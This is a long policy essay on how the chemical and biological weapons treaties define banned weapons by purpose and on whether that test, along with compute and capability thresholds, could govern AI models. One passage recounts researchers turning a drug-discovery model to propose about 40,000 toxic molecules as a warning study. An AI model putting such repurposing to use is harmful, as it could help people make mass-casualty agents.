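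Negotiators needed a way to ban preparations for chemical warfare without banning the chemical industry. The Trench (2018) traces the foundations of the general-purpose criterion to a May 1932 report by a committee of the disarmament conference in Geneva. The conference and its draft treaty failed. The idea returned when Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons before chemical ones. On 5 August 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a biological weapons treaty, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty later copied the criterion from the biological one.

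Perry Robinson (1998), in *The CWC Verification Regime*, gives two reasons for preferring the criterion to a list. First, a list covers only the agents its drafters know about, so it would miss any that a government kept secret or that a chemist discovered after the treaty was signed. Second, a list would ban too much. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were all poison gases in the First World War, and factories now use all three in huge amounts. Some medicines are toxic enough to cause the same problem.

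A dispute from the 1980s shows how broadly the criterion applies. The United States was developing binary weapons, shells in which two less toxic chemicals mix during flight to form a nerve agent. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted the treaty to name these weapons. The United States replied that the general definition already covered them. Bernauer thought the ingredients might one day be too harmless and too widely traded to ban outright. He concluded that the criterion would then apply as a last resort, since the mixture that reached the target would still be a weapon.

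### What the schedules are for

The chemical treaty does have lists, called schedules, but uses them to determine which chemicals companies and governments must report and where the OPCW sends inspectors. In 1993, the schedules covered 14 families of chemicals and 29 individual ones, out of the many millions of toxic chemicals and precursors the treaty applies to. *The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* (Perry Robinson and Meselson, 1993) summarises these limits.

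| Group | Limit on holding or making it | Reporting and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: the main nerve and mustard agents, with almost no civilian use | A country may hold 1 tonne in total, and may make more than 10 kg a year only at one special site | Close surveillance of that site |
| Schedule 2: dual-use chemicals made on a smaller scale | None | Plants report above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and inspections begin at ten times that |
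| Schedule 3: dual-use chemicals made in bulk | None | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year, and inspections begin at 200 |
| Most other organic chemicals | None | Plants report above 200 tonnes a year, or above 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

These thresholds are administrative. The operator of a plant that makes 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical has nothing to report, but if the operator intends to poison people with the chemical, all 29 tonnes are a chemical weapon. An operator that makes 5,000 tonnes for a peaceful purpose has done nothing wrong, provided that it reports them. The schedules are also easier to change than the treaty's articles. Amending an article requires a special conference, whereas a technical change to a schedule takes effect automatically if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days.

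A drawback of this arrangement is that governments tend to focus on the listed chemicals, while the ban covers far more than anyone routinely checks. In its analysis of the treaty, the U.S. government says that Article II defines the ban, but predicts that most countries will focus on the schedules. For unlisted chemicals, the treaty requires each country to take "the necessary measures" to keep toxic chemicals to permitted purposes, and lets each country decide what those measures are. Perry Robinson found in 1998 that several important members had not yet passed the laws they needed. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, reports that experts at a workshop that year complained of a trend towards a narrower reading of the treaty.

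### A factory with a tank of phosgene

Suppose a factory uses phosgene to make an ingredient of plastic foam. It produces two tonnes of phosgene a day, about 700 tonnes a year, and uses it up almost immediately because it is dangerous to store. The annual output is above both Schedule 3 thresholds, so the factory reports it and inspectors may visit. They would find about two tonnes in the pipes and tanks. The phosgene is not a chemical weapon, because its purpose is industrial and the amount is what a foam factory of that size would need.

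Suppose the inspectors return and find 700 tonnes in cylinders, a year's supply, although the factory is making no more foam than before. The manager still gives the same purpose, which might be true if the company is about to expand or fears a shortage. But an expansion leaves evidence such as building permits, new reactors and customer orders. If there is none, and comparable factories keep a day's supply, the quantity no longer fits the purpose. The stock would then count as a chemical weapon, even if nobody found a document that mentioned war.

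The treaty doesn't fix the number of tonnes at which this happens. A factory ten times the size could reasonably hold ten times as much, so the judgement depends on comparing the stock with the work. This makes the test flexible but easy to argue about. The form of the material matters too. If the inspectors found the original two tonnes inside artillery shells, the stock would fail the test because of its type, even though the amount was fine for making foam.

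A small workshop that makes 20 tonnes a year is harder to catch, because it falls below the reporting threshold and gets no routine inspections. The ban still applies if the owner plans to sell the gas to a militia, but someone has to discover the plan before the ban can be enforced. The treaty lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The other country can't refuse, although it can take up to 120 hours to give inspectors access. By 2018, more than twenty years after the treaty came into force, no country had ever used this power.

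### The Novichok agents

On 4 March 2018, someone tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. The treaty's schedules listed none of them. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility. According to Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018) and the posts published alongside it, one strand of the Russian position treated the three schedules as central to the ban.

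Under Article II, the Novichok was a chemical weapon whether or not it was on a list, because it can kill and killing a former spy is not a permitted purpose. If the schedules had defined the ban, the attackers would have committed attempted murder but would not have used a chemical weapon. Pearson had written sixteen years earlier that it was incorrect to see a gap in the treaty for the Novichoks. Chlorine, also unlisted, became a chemical weapon under the same rule when attackers released it on people in Syria.

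The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1 in October 2018. The treaty's members adopted that proposal and another from Russia on 27 November 2019. The changes were the first additions to the treaty's schedules, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date they took effect. UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) calls the agreement an important sign of cooperation at a time when members were accusing one another of breaking the treaty.

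Chemistry World points out that using a Novichok in Salisbury was already a breach before the listing, which gave the OPCW the right to monitor the agents and the acquisition of their precursors. Since June 2020, countries have had to account for even small research samples. For decades before the attack and about two years after it, the Novichoks were treated like any other unlisted chemical. Countries could not lawfully hold them as weapons but did not have to declare small amounts used for research.

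### Tear gas and the law enforcement exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals for any purpose it doesn't exempt, so anyone who wants to keep a chemical weapon has a reason to stretch an exception. Governments have stretched the law enforcement exception the most, mainly with riot control agents such as tear gas. The treaty defines these as unlisted chemicals that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects soon wear off. Police may use them, but member countries promise not to use them "as a method of warfare".

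This distinction lets a government use a gas on its own citizens that it may not use on an enemy. Armies, however, use irritants differently. In Vietnam, American forces used them to make other weapons more effective, and Bernauer adds the common argument that using one gas on the battlefield can lead to the use of worse ones. The United States had long maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover irritants, and it wanted to keep them for uses such as rescue missions and riots in prisoner-of-war camps.

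Some American officials concluded that the treaty restricted only the use of riot control agents in war. On this reading the agents were never "chemical weapons", so a country could make and store as much of them as it liked. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Justin Smith and the biologist Matthew Meselson disputed that view in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They argued that tear gas is a toxic chemical under Article II because it incapacitates people temporarily, so it has to pass the same test as any other toxic chemical. They applied the test to a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. The shells have no industrial or medical use, and no police force fires howitzers at a crowd. Troops might need a few for training, but not a stockpile, so the shells would be chemical weapons even if their owner never fired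 one.

The reading that counts tear gas as a toxic chemical seems the better one, because the treaty's definition includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation and does not exempt tear gas. The words "types and quantities" matter because the rival reading would have allowed a full arsenal.

The treaty's failure to define "law enforcement" is a more serious weakness. *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), an editorial in a bulletin that Meselson and Perry Robinson edited, asked whose law the phrase meant and where a country could enforce it. A government fighting rebels could say it was enforcing its criminal law. Countries have to declare which chemicals they hold for riot control, but they don't have to name those they hold for other police work. The editorial traced the vague wording to a negotiating deadline in August 1992, which left governments too little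 time to agree on anything clearer. A few wanted room for disabling chemicals beyond ordinary policing, others wanted to allow domestic policing only, and one needed to protect its use of poisons in executions.

The warning came true in October 2002, when Russian forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could describe the operation as law enforcement, and the first conference to review the treaty, in April 2003, failed to address such agents. The members did not decide until December 2021, by a vote rather than by consensus, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. Tear gas has also returned to the battlefield. In November 2024, the OPCW reported that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common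 riot control agent.

### Design and capability tests in other treaties

The same article of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies a different test to hardware. Shells, bombs and other devices count as chemical weapons only if they were "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxic chemicals. Equipment for using such munitions must meet a similar condition. The U.S. government's analysis notes that ordinary artillery and aircraft are therefore outside the definition, although they can deliver poison gas. A shell built to spread smoke is also outside it.

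Like the Budapest Convention's rule on hacking tools, this test depends on what the designer was trying to make. The drafters could use a narrower test for hardware because the wider test covers the chemical inside. If soldiers fill smoke shells with nerve agent, the agent is already a chemical weapon, whatever the shells were designed for.

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, part of a treaty on conventional weapons, has no such second layer. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. Armies also use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle the sensors on enemy equipment, and some of these can damage eyes. The protocol expressly excludes blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use, but it requires armies to take all feasible precautions against it, including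 training.

Suppose a company builds a laser rangefinder and tests later reveal that it blinds anyone who looks at it from a kilometre away. The ban doesn't apply because nobody designed it to do that. The army that bought it has to take precautions but can keep using it. A rival's laser with the same beam would be illegal if it were built to blind soldiers. For unplanned capabilities, a ban written this way has the same gap as an intent-based ban, except that users must take precautions.

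The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 takes the opposite approach and bans a type of device whatever its purpose. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The negotiators included the other devices because engineers in the 1960s seriously proposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and a device built for digging could also destroy a city. Under the treaty, countries with nuclear weapons would instead share any benefits of peaceful explosions. India tested a device in 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, which would have broken the treaty if India had joined.

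The treaty is less strict about materials. A country may enrich uranium or separate plutonium for peaceful purposes if it accepts inspections to check that none of it goes into explosives. So purpose matters for the materials but not for the finished bomb. This distinction makes sense because almost nobody needs a nuclear explosive for anything other than a weapon, so a flat ban would do little harm, whereas a flat ban on chlorine would close water treatment plants. The general-purpose criterion is most useful where the same thing is both dangerous and beneficial, and banning it would be intolerable.

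### Discoveries that nobody intended

All of these tests were designed for people who know what they have. The chemical treaty does provide for one kind of accident, in which an industrial process unavoidably produces small amounts of a chemical weapon agent as a by-product. The treaty does not treat the plant as a weapons factory if the by-product is at most 3% of its output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. This rule works because a chemist can measure the by-product and compare it with a fixed limit, so it is less useful for a discovery that nobody expected.

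The best-known surprise of that kind came from researchers in Canberra, Australia, who modified the mousepox virus hoping to make mice infertile and so control mouse plagues. The modified virus killed the mice instead, including many vaccinated against mousepox. It doesn't infect people, but the result suggested that someone might be able to make related viruses more dangerous too. The team published its work in 2001, partly as a warning.

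The Biological Weapons Convention barely applied to this experiment, because its purpose was peaceful and it involved only ordinary laboratory amounts. Afterwards, the treaty would have forbidden anyone to develop or keep the virus for hostile purposes, or to hold more of it than peaceful research could justify. But it did not require the researchers to look for the danger beforehand, report it once they found it, or consider whether to publish. Because the treaty controls materials, it did not cover the most worrying product of the experiment, which was knowledge.

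Two other immunologists in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, replied in the same journal that earlier studies should have led the team to expect its result. If they were right, a careful reviewer could have raised the problem before the experiment began, even though the team had no bad purpose for a court or an inspector to find.

The United States built that idea into its research rules. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council cited the mousepox work when it recommended that laboratories review certain kinds of experiment in advance. The government adopted a policy along those lines in 2012 and extended it to research institutions in 2014. The policy covered work with 15 listed germs and toxins if the work produced, aimed to produce or could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce one of seven worrying effects, such as making a vaccine less effective. For such work,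 the institution and the government agency funding it had to weigh the risks and agree on precautions.

That sentence combines three triggers that other laws treat separately. "Aims to produce" is about purpose, "reasonably anticipated" is about foreseeability, and "produces" is about the result, whether or not anyone expected it. A scientist could therefore come under the policy halfway through a project. But the policy applied only to listed agents. Mousepox virus wasn't among them, so the policy would not have covered the experiment that helped inspire it. The general-purpose criterion avoids this gap by covering every agent, but a funding agency could hardly review every project in biology.

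A broader policy published in 2024 added many more agents and kept the test of what researchers could reasonably anticipate. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The deadline passed that September without a replacement. The 2024 wording is therefore more reliable as an example of how such a rule can work than as a statement of what American laboratories must do now.

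The order defines what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a disease agent more harmful or more infectious. It covers such research if it has potentially serious consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of several listed outcomes. Unlike the general-purpose criterion, the word "achieve" covers results that nobody wanted or predicted. But a laboratory can't apply that part of the test until an experiment has produced the result, and by then the agent already exists. A reviewer who asks what the work can reasonably be expected to produce may be able to stop it earlier, if somebody on the panel thinks of the relevant danger.

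## Whether the weapons treaties' purpose test can work for AI models

The chemical and biological weapons treaties already forbid using AI to make such weapons. A separate question is whether governments could write a purpose test like the treaties' for AI models, so that a company would need an acceptable reason to hold a model with a dangerous ability. That would be a new rule, and parts of the treaties' test would be hard to apply to AI models.

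### AI under the existing treaties

Under the general-purpose criterion, whether a chemical or germ is banned depends on what it is for, however it was designed. The arms control researcher Oliver Meier (2024) therefore concludes that the criterion applies "whether AI comes into play or not". Marc-Michael Blum agrees in the chemical weapons chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), and adds that the ban will cover any new chemicals that appear. In *The INTENT Framework* (2025), Bijl, Cürük and Ding take the same view of AI-designed germs under the biological treaty.

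A government that used AI to develop a nerve agent would break the chemical treaty, just as it would if its chemists had worked without AI. The treaties also require governments to pass national laws that cover terrorists and other individuals.

It is much less clear that the treaties cover the AI model itself. The chemical treaty's definition covers toxic chemicals, munitions and certain equipment for using them, and a file of weights is none of these. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, argues that governments could use the biological treaty to condemn a harmful product, but that its text does not address the earlier activities that made the product possible. In Giordano's view, the weapon may now be a series of steps involving data, design software and laboratory services, spread across several countries, rather than a single object.

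In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) propose adding "digital systems, computer code" to the biological treaty's definition of a weapon, which suggests that they doubt the present text covers software. But their wording would cover only code "designed to" enable the production or use of a biological agent, or to disrupt the supply of essential biological products. A general-purpose model with an unplanned capability in biology would still fall outside the definition. Governments have disagreed even about whether the treaty covers insects. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands said that it did not, as Bijl and colleagues recount.

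### The drug-discovery model

In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company. They took a model that the company used to look for safe medicines and had it propose toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had listed about 40,000, some predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not release the list.

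The researchers almost certainly did not break the chemical weapons treaty. Nobody made any of the molecules, and a predicted molecule is not a toxic chemical. The researchers also wanted to warn people about the danger, and the treaty permits work on protection against chemical weapons.

If a government ran the same search to choose a new poison for its army, it could breach the treaty before anyone entered a laboratory, because the treaty bans developing chemical weapons as well as making them. But the treaty doesn't define "develop", and it lists research among the permitted purposes. The government could say it was only studying toxicity, and an inspector would have no stockpile to check that explanation against.

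In both versions, the company could lawfully keep the model. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out that the researchers did not normally look for new poisons, and found them "almost as an afterthought". The company couldn't easily have removed the ability, because a model that helps chemists avoid toxic molecules has to recognise them. Some experts doubt that anyone would bother to make and test such molecules when existing agents are already deadly enough. If they are right, the experiment is less worrying, but the company's legal position is the same.

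### What the OPCW's working group concluded

The OPCW, which administers the chemical treaty, had 15 experts study AI during 2025. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found that AI tools can reduce the expertise and time needed to design a toxic chemical and plan how to make it. It also described automated laboratories that carry out instructions sent over the internet, so a customer never touches the chemicals. Inspectors who watch for purchases of chemicals and equipment may therefore get "only a partial picture".

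The group said that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It recommended that the organisation keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and tell them about the treaty. It also described steps these companies could take, such as checking a customer's identity and stated purpose, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, notes that the OPCW cannot compel an AI company to hand over its test results or to consult it before releasing a model.

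The group's recommendation that the OPCW draw up a list of signs of AI misuse for national authorities comes close to a purpose test. One suggested sign is that somebody acquires or makes toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". As under the general-purpose criterion, the activity is suspicious because nobody has given a good reason for it. But the suggested signs concern what people do with AI tools, and a company wouldn't have to justify its tool's abilities.

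Blum found a similar gap in export controls. The Australia Group, an informal club of 42 countries and the EU, keeps common lists of chemicals and equipment whose export its members control, but those lists did not mention AI. He suggested adding software that is particularly relevant to developing new chemical agents. In January 2025, he also advised the EU to draft further rules but wait before adopting them, because the risks were still unclear. Developers' uncertainty about whether their models could help novices make weapons has since weakened the case for waiting.

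### Carrying the test over, part by part

The nearest precedent is a long-running debate about cyber weapons. *Cyber Weapons Convention* (2010) called the chemical treaty a useful model for an agreement on cyberspace. Brown and Friedman, in *A Cyber Warfare Convention?*, were more doubtful, mainly because compliance would be hard to verify. They wrote that a nuclear weapons programme needs huge buildings and radioactive material, while an advanced cyber warfare base could look just like a college dormitory. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports another objection from Pleil and colleagues, that civilians carry laptops and smartphones but not missiles.

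The most attractive part of the general-purpose criterion is the default ban with exceptions. Suppose a model turns out to be able to cause blackouts by manipulating electricity markets. A list of forbidden abilities might well omit this, just as the chemical schedules omitted the Novichoks. Under a default ban, the developer would have to show a permitted purpose for the ability even if no legislator had foreseen that ability.

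A default ban still has to define what it applies to. The chemical treaty applies to toxic chemicals, and chemists can test for toxicity. An AI rule would need to describe dangerous abilities in general terms, and how much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. *Article IV*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' draft treaty against superintelligence, avoids this problem by basing its rules on the number of calculations in a training run. Developers could freely carry out runs below 10²² calculations. Larger runs would come under a new international agency, whose council could authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The structure resembles the chemical treaty's, but the size of a training run doesn't show what the finished model can do.

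The purpose part of the test is harder to transfer to AI models. A factory that makes plastic foam holds and uses its own phosgene, so an inspector can compare the amount in stock with the amount the work requires. The developer of a general-purpose model always has a peaceful purpose, selling a useful assistant, but it sells access to millions of people who each have their own purpose. Blum gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to spray pesticide over farmland as efficiently as possible. A farmer and a terrorist could send the same request. This part of the test therefore works much better for a customer with one declared project than for the company that built the model.

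"Type" would have to mean an ability with no adequate peaceful justification, and few abilities clearly meet that description. Programmers need to find flaws in software to repair them, and vaccine researchers need virology. The OPCW's experts want the organisation to explore AI tools that could find new routes to known chemical weapons from uncontrolled ingredients, to find gaps in its monitoring. If even that ability has a peaceful use, a ban by type of ability would prohibit very little.

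The purpose test may work better for complete systems than for models alone. Police can justify having tear gas, but not loading it into howitzer shells. Similarly, a security company can justify a model that writes exploits, but would struggle to justify combining it with software that spreads between strangers' computers and hides who sent it. Reinhold and Reuter (2021) propose identifying cyber weapons by features analysts can measure before anyone uses the software. They meant this approach for malicious programs, and it would suit a finished attack tool better than a general-purpose model.

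### What could replace quantity

Quantity has no obvious counterpart for AI models. A single copy of a model's weights can help one person design a vaccine and another plan an attack, and a second copy costs almost nothing. An inspector who finds the file therefore learns much less about its owner's purpose than one who finds an oversized stock of phosgene.

Other measures might achieve some of the same results. A company might say it keeps a model with strong hacking skills only to help people repair widely used software.

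| Measure | Consistent with that purpose | Hard to reconcile with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to run the model | Enough to check the partners' programs | A thousand times as much, with no new partners |
| Copies of the weights | A few, in guarded data centres | A public download page |
| Breadth of access | Staff of organisations that maintain the software | Anyone with an email address |
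| Safeguards | Identity checks, records of use, filters | None |

Computing is the closest to a physical quantity, because it takes chips and electricity, and data centres can record how much each customer uses. But a large honest business may use more than a small criminal one. The number of copies outside the developer's control matters mainly when it goes from zero to one, because whoever has the first copy can make more.

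How widely a developer shares a model is more informative about its purpose. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* recounts how Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. This fitted the stated aim of repairing software much better than unrestricted access would have. The drawback is that a developer or regulator has to choose who counts as a defender, and may leave out small organisations with vulnerable systems.

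Bijl and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for treating missing safeguards as evidence, though it covers biology laboratories. Investigators can hardly ever prove hostile intent, so the proposal is to infer it, or dangerous carelessness, from the absence of safeguards such as risk assessments, emergency plans and a justification for the quantity of samples in storage. Inspectors would score a laboratory from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency, and could then average the scores. A result in the worst tier could lead to a formal investigation. Because the scale is gradual, inspectors could give a poor score without directly accusing a country of making weapons.

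Averaging the scores can hide a serious danger. A laboratory with excellent paperwork could score 1 for oversight, negligence and transparency but 4, the worst possible score, for technical risk. Its average of 1.75 would place it near the "probably peaceful" tier. An AI version should let one very bad score trigger an inquiry. Bijl and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can blur the difference between accidents and deliberate violations. That is partly an advantage for unplanned capabilities, because regulators could act without first deciding which had occurred.

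### A model clause and three tests

The purpose test can apply to people as well as countries. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) printed a draft convention on criminal responsibility that took its definitions of chemical and biological weapons from the two treaties. A similar clause for AI, invented here as an illustration, might read as follows.

> No one may develop, acquire, keep or supply a model with a dangerous capability except for permitted purposes, and only if access to that capability and the safeguards around it are consistent with those purposes. A dangerous capability is any ability of a model, whether or not its developer sought it, that could substantially help someone kill or injure large numbers of people or disable an essential service. Permitted purposes are research, medicine, industry and other peaceful activities, and protection against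 attack, including finding and repairing software flaws.

A criminal gang pays a programmer to train a model that can shut down hospitals' computers until the hospitals pay a ransom. The programmer breaks the clause, however few people have access, because the purpose isn't permitted. An intent-based ban would also prohibit this. If a hospital orders the same tool to test its own systems, the purpose is permitted, and the programmer complies by giving it only to the hospital's security staff, but would break the clause by also selling it to anonymous buyers, even if they all said they were testers.

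An order from an intelligence agency would be harder to handle, because the clause has no exception for espionage or law enforcement. Governments would probably insist on one, and the history of tear gas under the chemical treaty suggests that they would then stretch it.

Suppose a company trains an assistant to write business software and sells it to the public. Nobody at the company knows that it can also break into power stations. The clause still covers the model because of the words "whether or not its developer sought it". The company's purpose is peaceful, and public access is consistent with selling an office assistant. But the clause refers to access to the dangerous capability, and there is no good reason for everyone to have help with attacking power stations, so the company is in breach from the day of release.

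If the clause referred to access to the model as a whole, the company would probably comply, and the clause would miss most unplanned capabilities. The stricter wording closes that gap, but a company could then break the law without knowing it. Prison would be unjust for the reasons the US Supreme Court gave in the case of the converted rifle, but an order to restrict the capability would be easier to defend. No regulator can apply the clause until somebody tests for the capability.

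Suppose the company's engineers discover the skill in March and leave the assistant on sale unchanged. The company now knows what it is supplying and has to explain why the public should have it. If it can't, a fine or even prosecution is much fairer than before the discovery. The company could comply by giving the full model only to organisations that protect power stations, and by reliably blocking requests to use the skill from everyone else. If it had already published the weights, it could do neither.

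The clause works best in this third case because it applies to keeping and supplying a model as well as developing it. It is hard, though, to decide what level of access is reasonable. An inspector can compare a foam factory with other foam factories, which change slowly. With AI, access that is reckless now may be reasonable a year later, once the power companies have repaired the flaws and several rivals sell equally good models. A regulator would have to keep revising its view, and companies would want to know that view in advance.

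### Whether the transfer is worth attempting

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the chemical treaty is a useful model because its mixture of openness, inspection and coordinated enforcement works even where harmful uses are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones, as they are with AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also takes some of its principles from the chemical treaty. Both proposals focus on computing, but the purpose test has a separate advantage. It covers abilities that nobody has named, and it requires an explanation from the company that knows most about the model. The company has to show a good purpose, with access and safeguards to match, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove a bad one.

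Opponents can reply that this puts the burden on the wrong people. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) think AI fits poorly with treaties that restrict things governments can define, limit and monitor. In their view, the danger depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and what decisions people let it influence. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) report a year-long study with weapons experts, which found that greater capability does not automatically lead to weapons and that intent remains a decisive factor. If they are right, governments should apply purpose tests mainly to users and their projects.

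*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) instead compares AI to cryptography, the mathematics behind secret codes. Like AI, cryptography consists of algorithms, runs on ordinary computers, has many legitimate uses and can both protect and harm. On this view, AI controls might end up resembling those governments have used for cryptography. The comparison fits small models that anyone can download, but it fits the most capable models less well because a few companies run them in large data centres and can decide who has access. For those companies, a purpose test looks workable when applied to supplying a known dangerous capability. It looks much less promising when applied to training, because the developer's purpose will nearly always be acceptable and nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

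Governments would also have to want an international treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of such a treaty, concedes that people don't yet universally regard AI as dangerous, the way they do chemical and biological weapons. It adds that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous. Brown and Friedman noticed that several countries had given up chemical or biological weapons without any treaty requiring it, which suggests they never found these weapons especially useful. Few governments see so little use in AI, or in the ability to break into an enemy's computers.

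## Rules triggered by compute and by measured capability

A regulator can apply a purpose test to a dangerous capability only after somebody has found it. Rules based on compute and measured capability are meant to ensure that somebody looks for such capabilities. They identify the models most likely to be dangerous, require tests of those models, and impose duties based on the results. The developer's aims don't matter at any of these stages, so in principle the rules cover unplanned capabilities as fully as planned ones.

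The process usually starts with a compute threshold, which is a set number of training calculations. Suppose a law requires tests of every model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company has to plan and pay for such a run, so it knows in advance that the law will apply. During and after training, evaluators check whether the model can perform dangerous tasks, for example by having it attack a simulated company network ten times. They compare the result with a capability threshold, such as finishing the attack in at least three of the ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview would have met this threshold in AISI's version of the test, where it finished three of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 never finished.

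When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer takes on duties, which usually get stricter as the ability gets more dangerous. The developer may have to report the test result to a government agency and protect the model's weights from theft. At a higher level, it may have to restrict the ability to approved customers, and at the highest level it may have to withhold the model or stop training it.

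The choice of score matters here, as it does in the dispute over emergent abilities. A threshold based on the average number of steps completed would have given a regulator some warning, because Opus 4.6 already got halfway through the attack, while one based only on finished attacks would have given none.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Compute thresholds count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Outsiders can estimate the total from two numbers. For each token of text, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again. That comes to six operations per weight per token:

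training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which agrees with Meta's own figure. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but little more than a third of the 10²⁶ in most American proposals. To reach 10²⁶ with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

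| Model | Weights used for each token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the compute estimate counts only 37 billion.

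The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of who would have to comply. If an Nvidia H100, a standard training chip since 2022, does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs around $140 million, and a run of 10²⁵ costs around $14 million. A university department or small start-up is unlikely to cross the higher threshold by training a model of its own. But the price of computing keeps falling, so a fixed threshold gradually covers companies further from the frontier.

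### How compute and ability come apart

Better training methods weaken the connection in the other direction. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years and 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four. The four-year figure is below every threshold mentioned so far, although the ability would be just as dangerous.

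Training after the first run also affects a model's capability. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model at the time, on several mathematics and programming tests, yet its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the large model's skill with little compute. And a model often does better when it can work on a problem for longer, but a count of training FLOP leaves out that computing because it happens when somebody uses the model.

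Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, raised a version of this objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. He thought a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly to support a fixed compute threshold.

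Compute is easy to measure, companies know it before training, outsiders can check it to some extent, and it correlates loosely with general ability. For these reasons, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators use compute thresholds as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine, but warned against using them alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Limiting thresholds to this role answers much of the criticism of them. Testing a few harmless models unnecessarily is tolerable, but missing a dangerous one is worse, so a law also needs some other way to cover models below the threshold.

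### Article 51 of the EU's AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also classify a model this way if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk.

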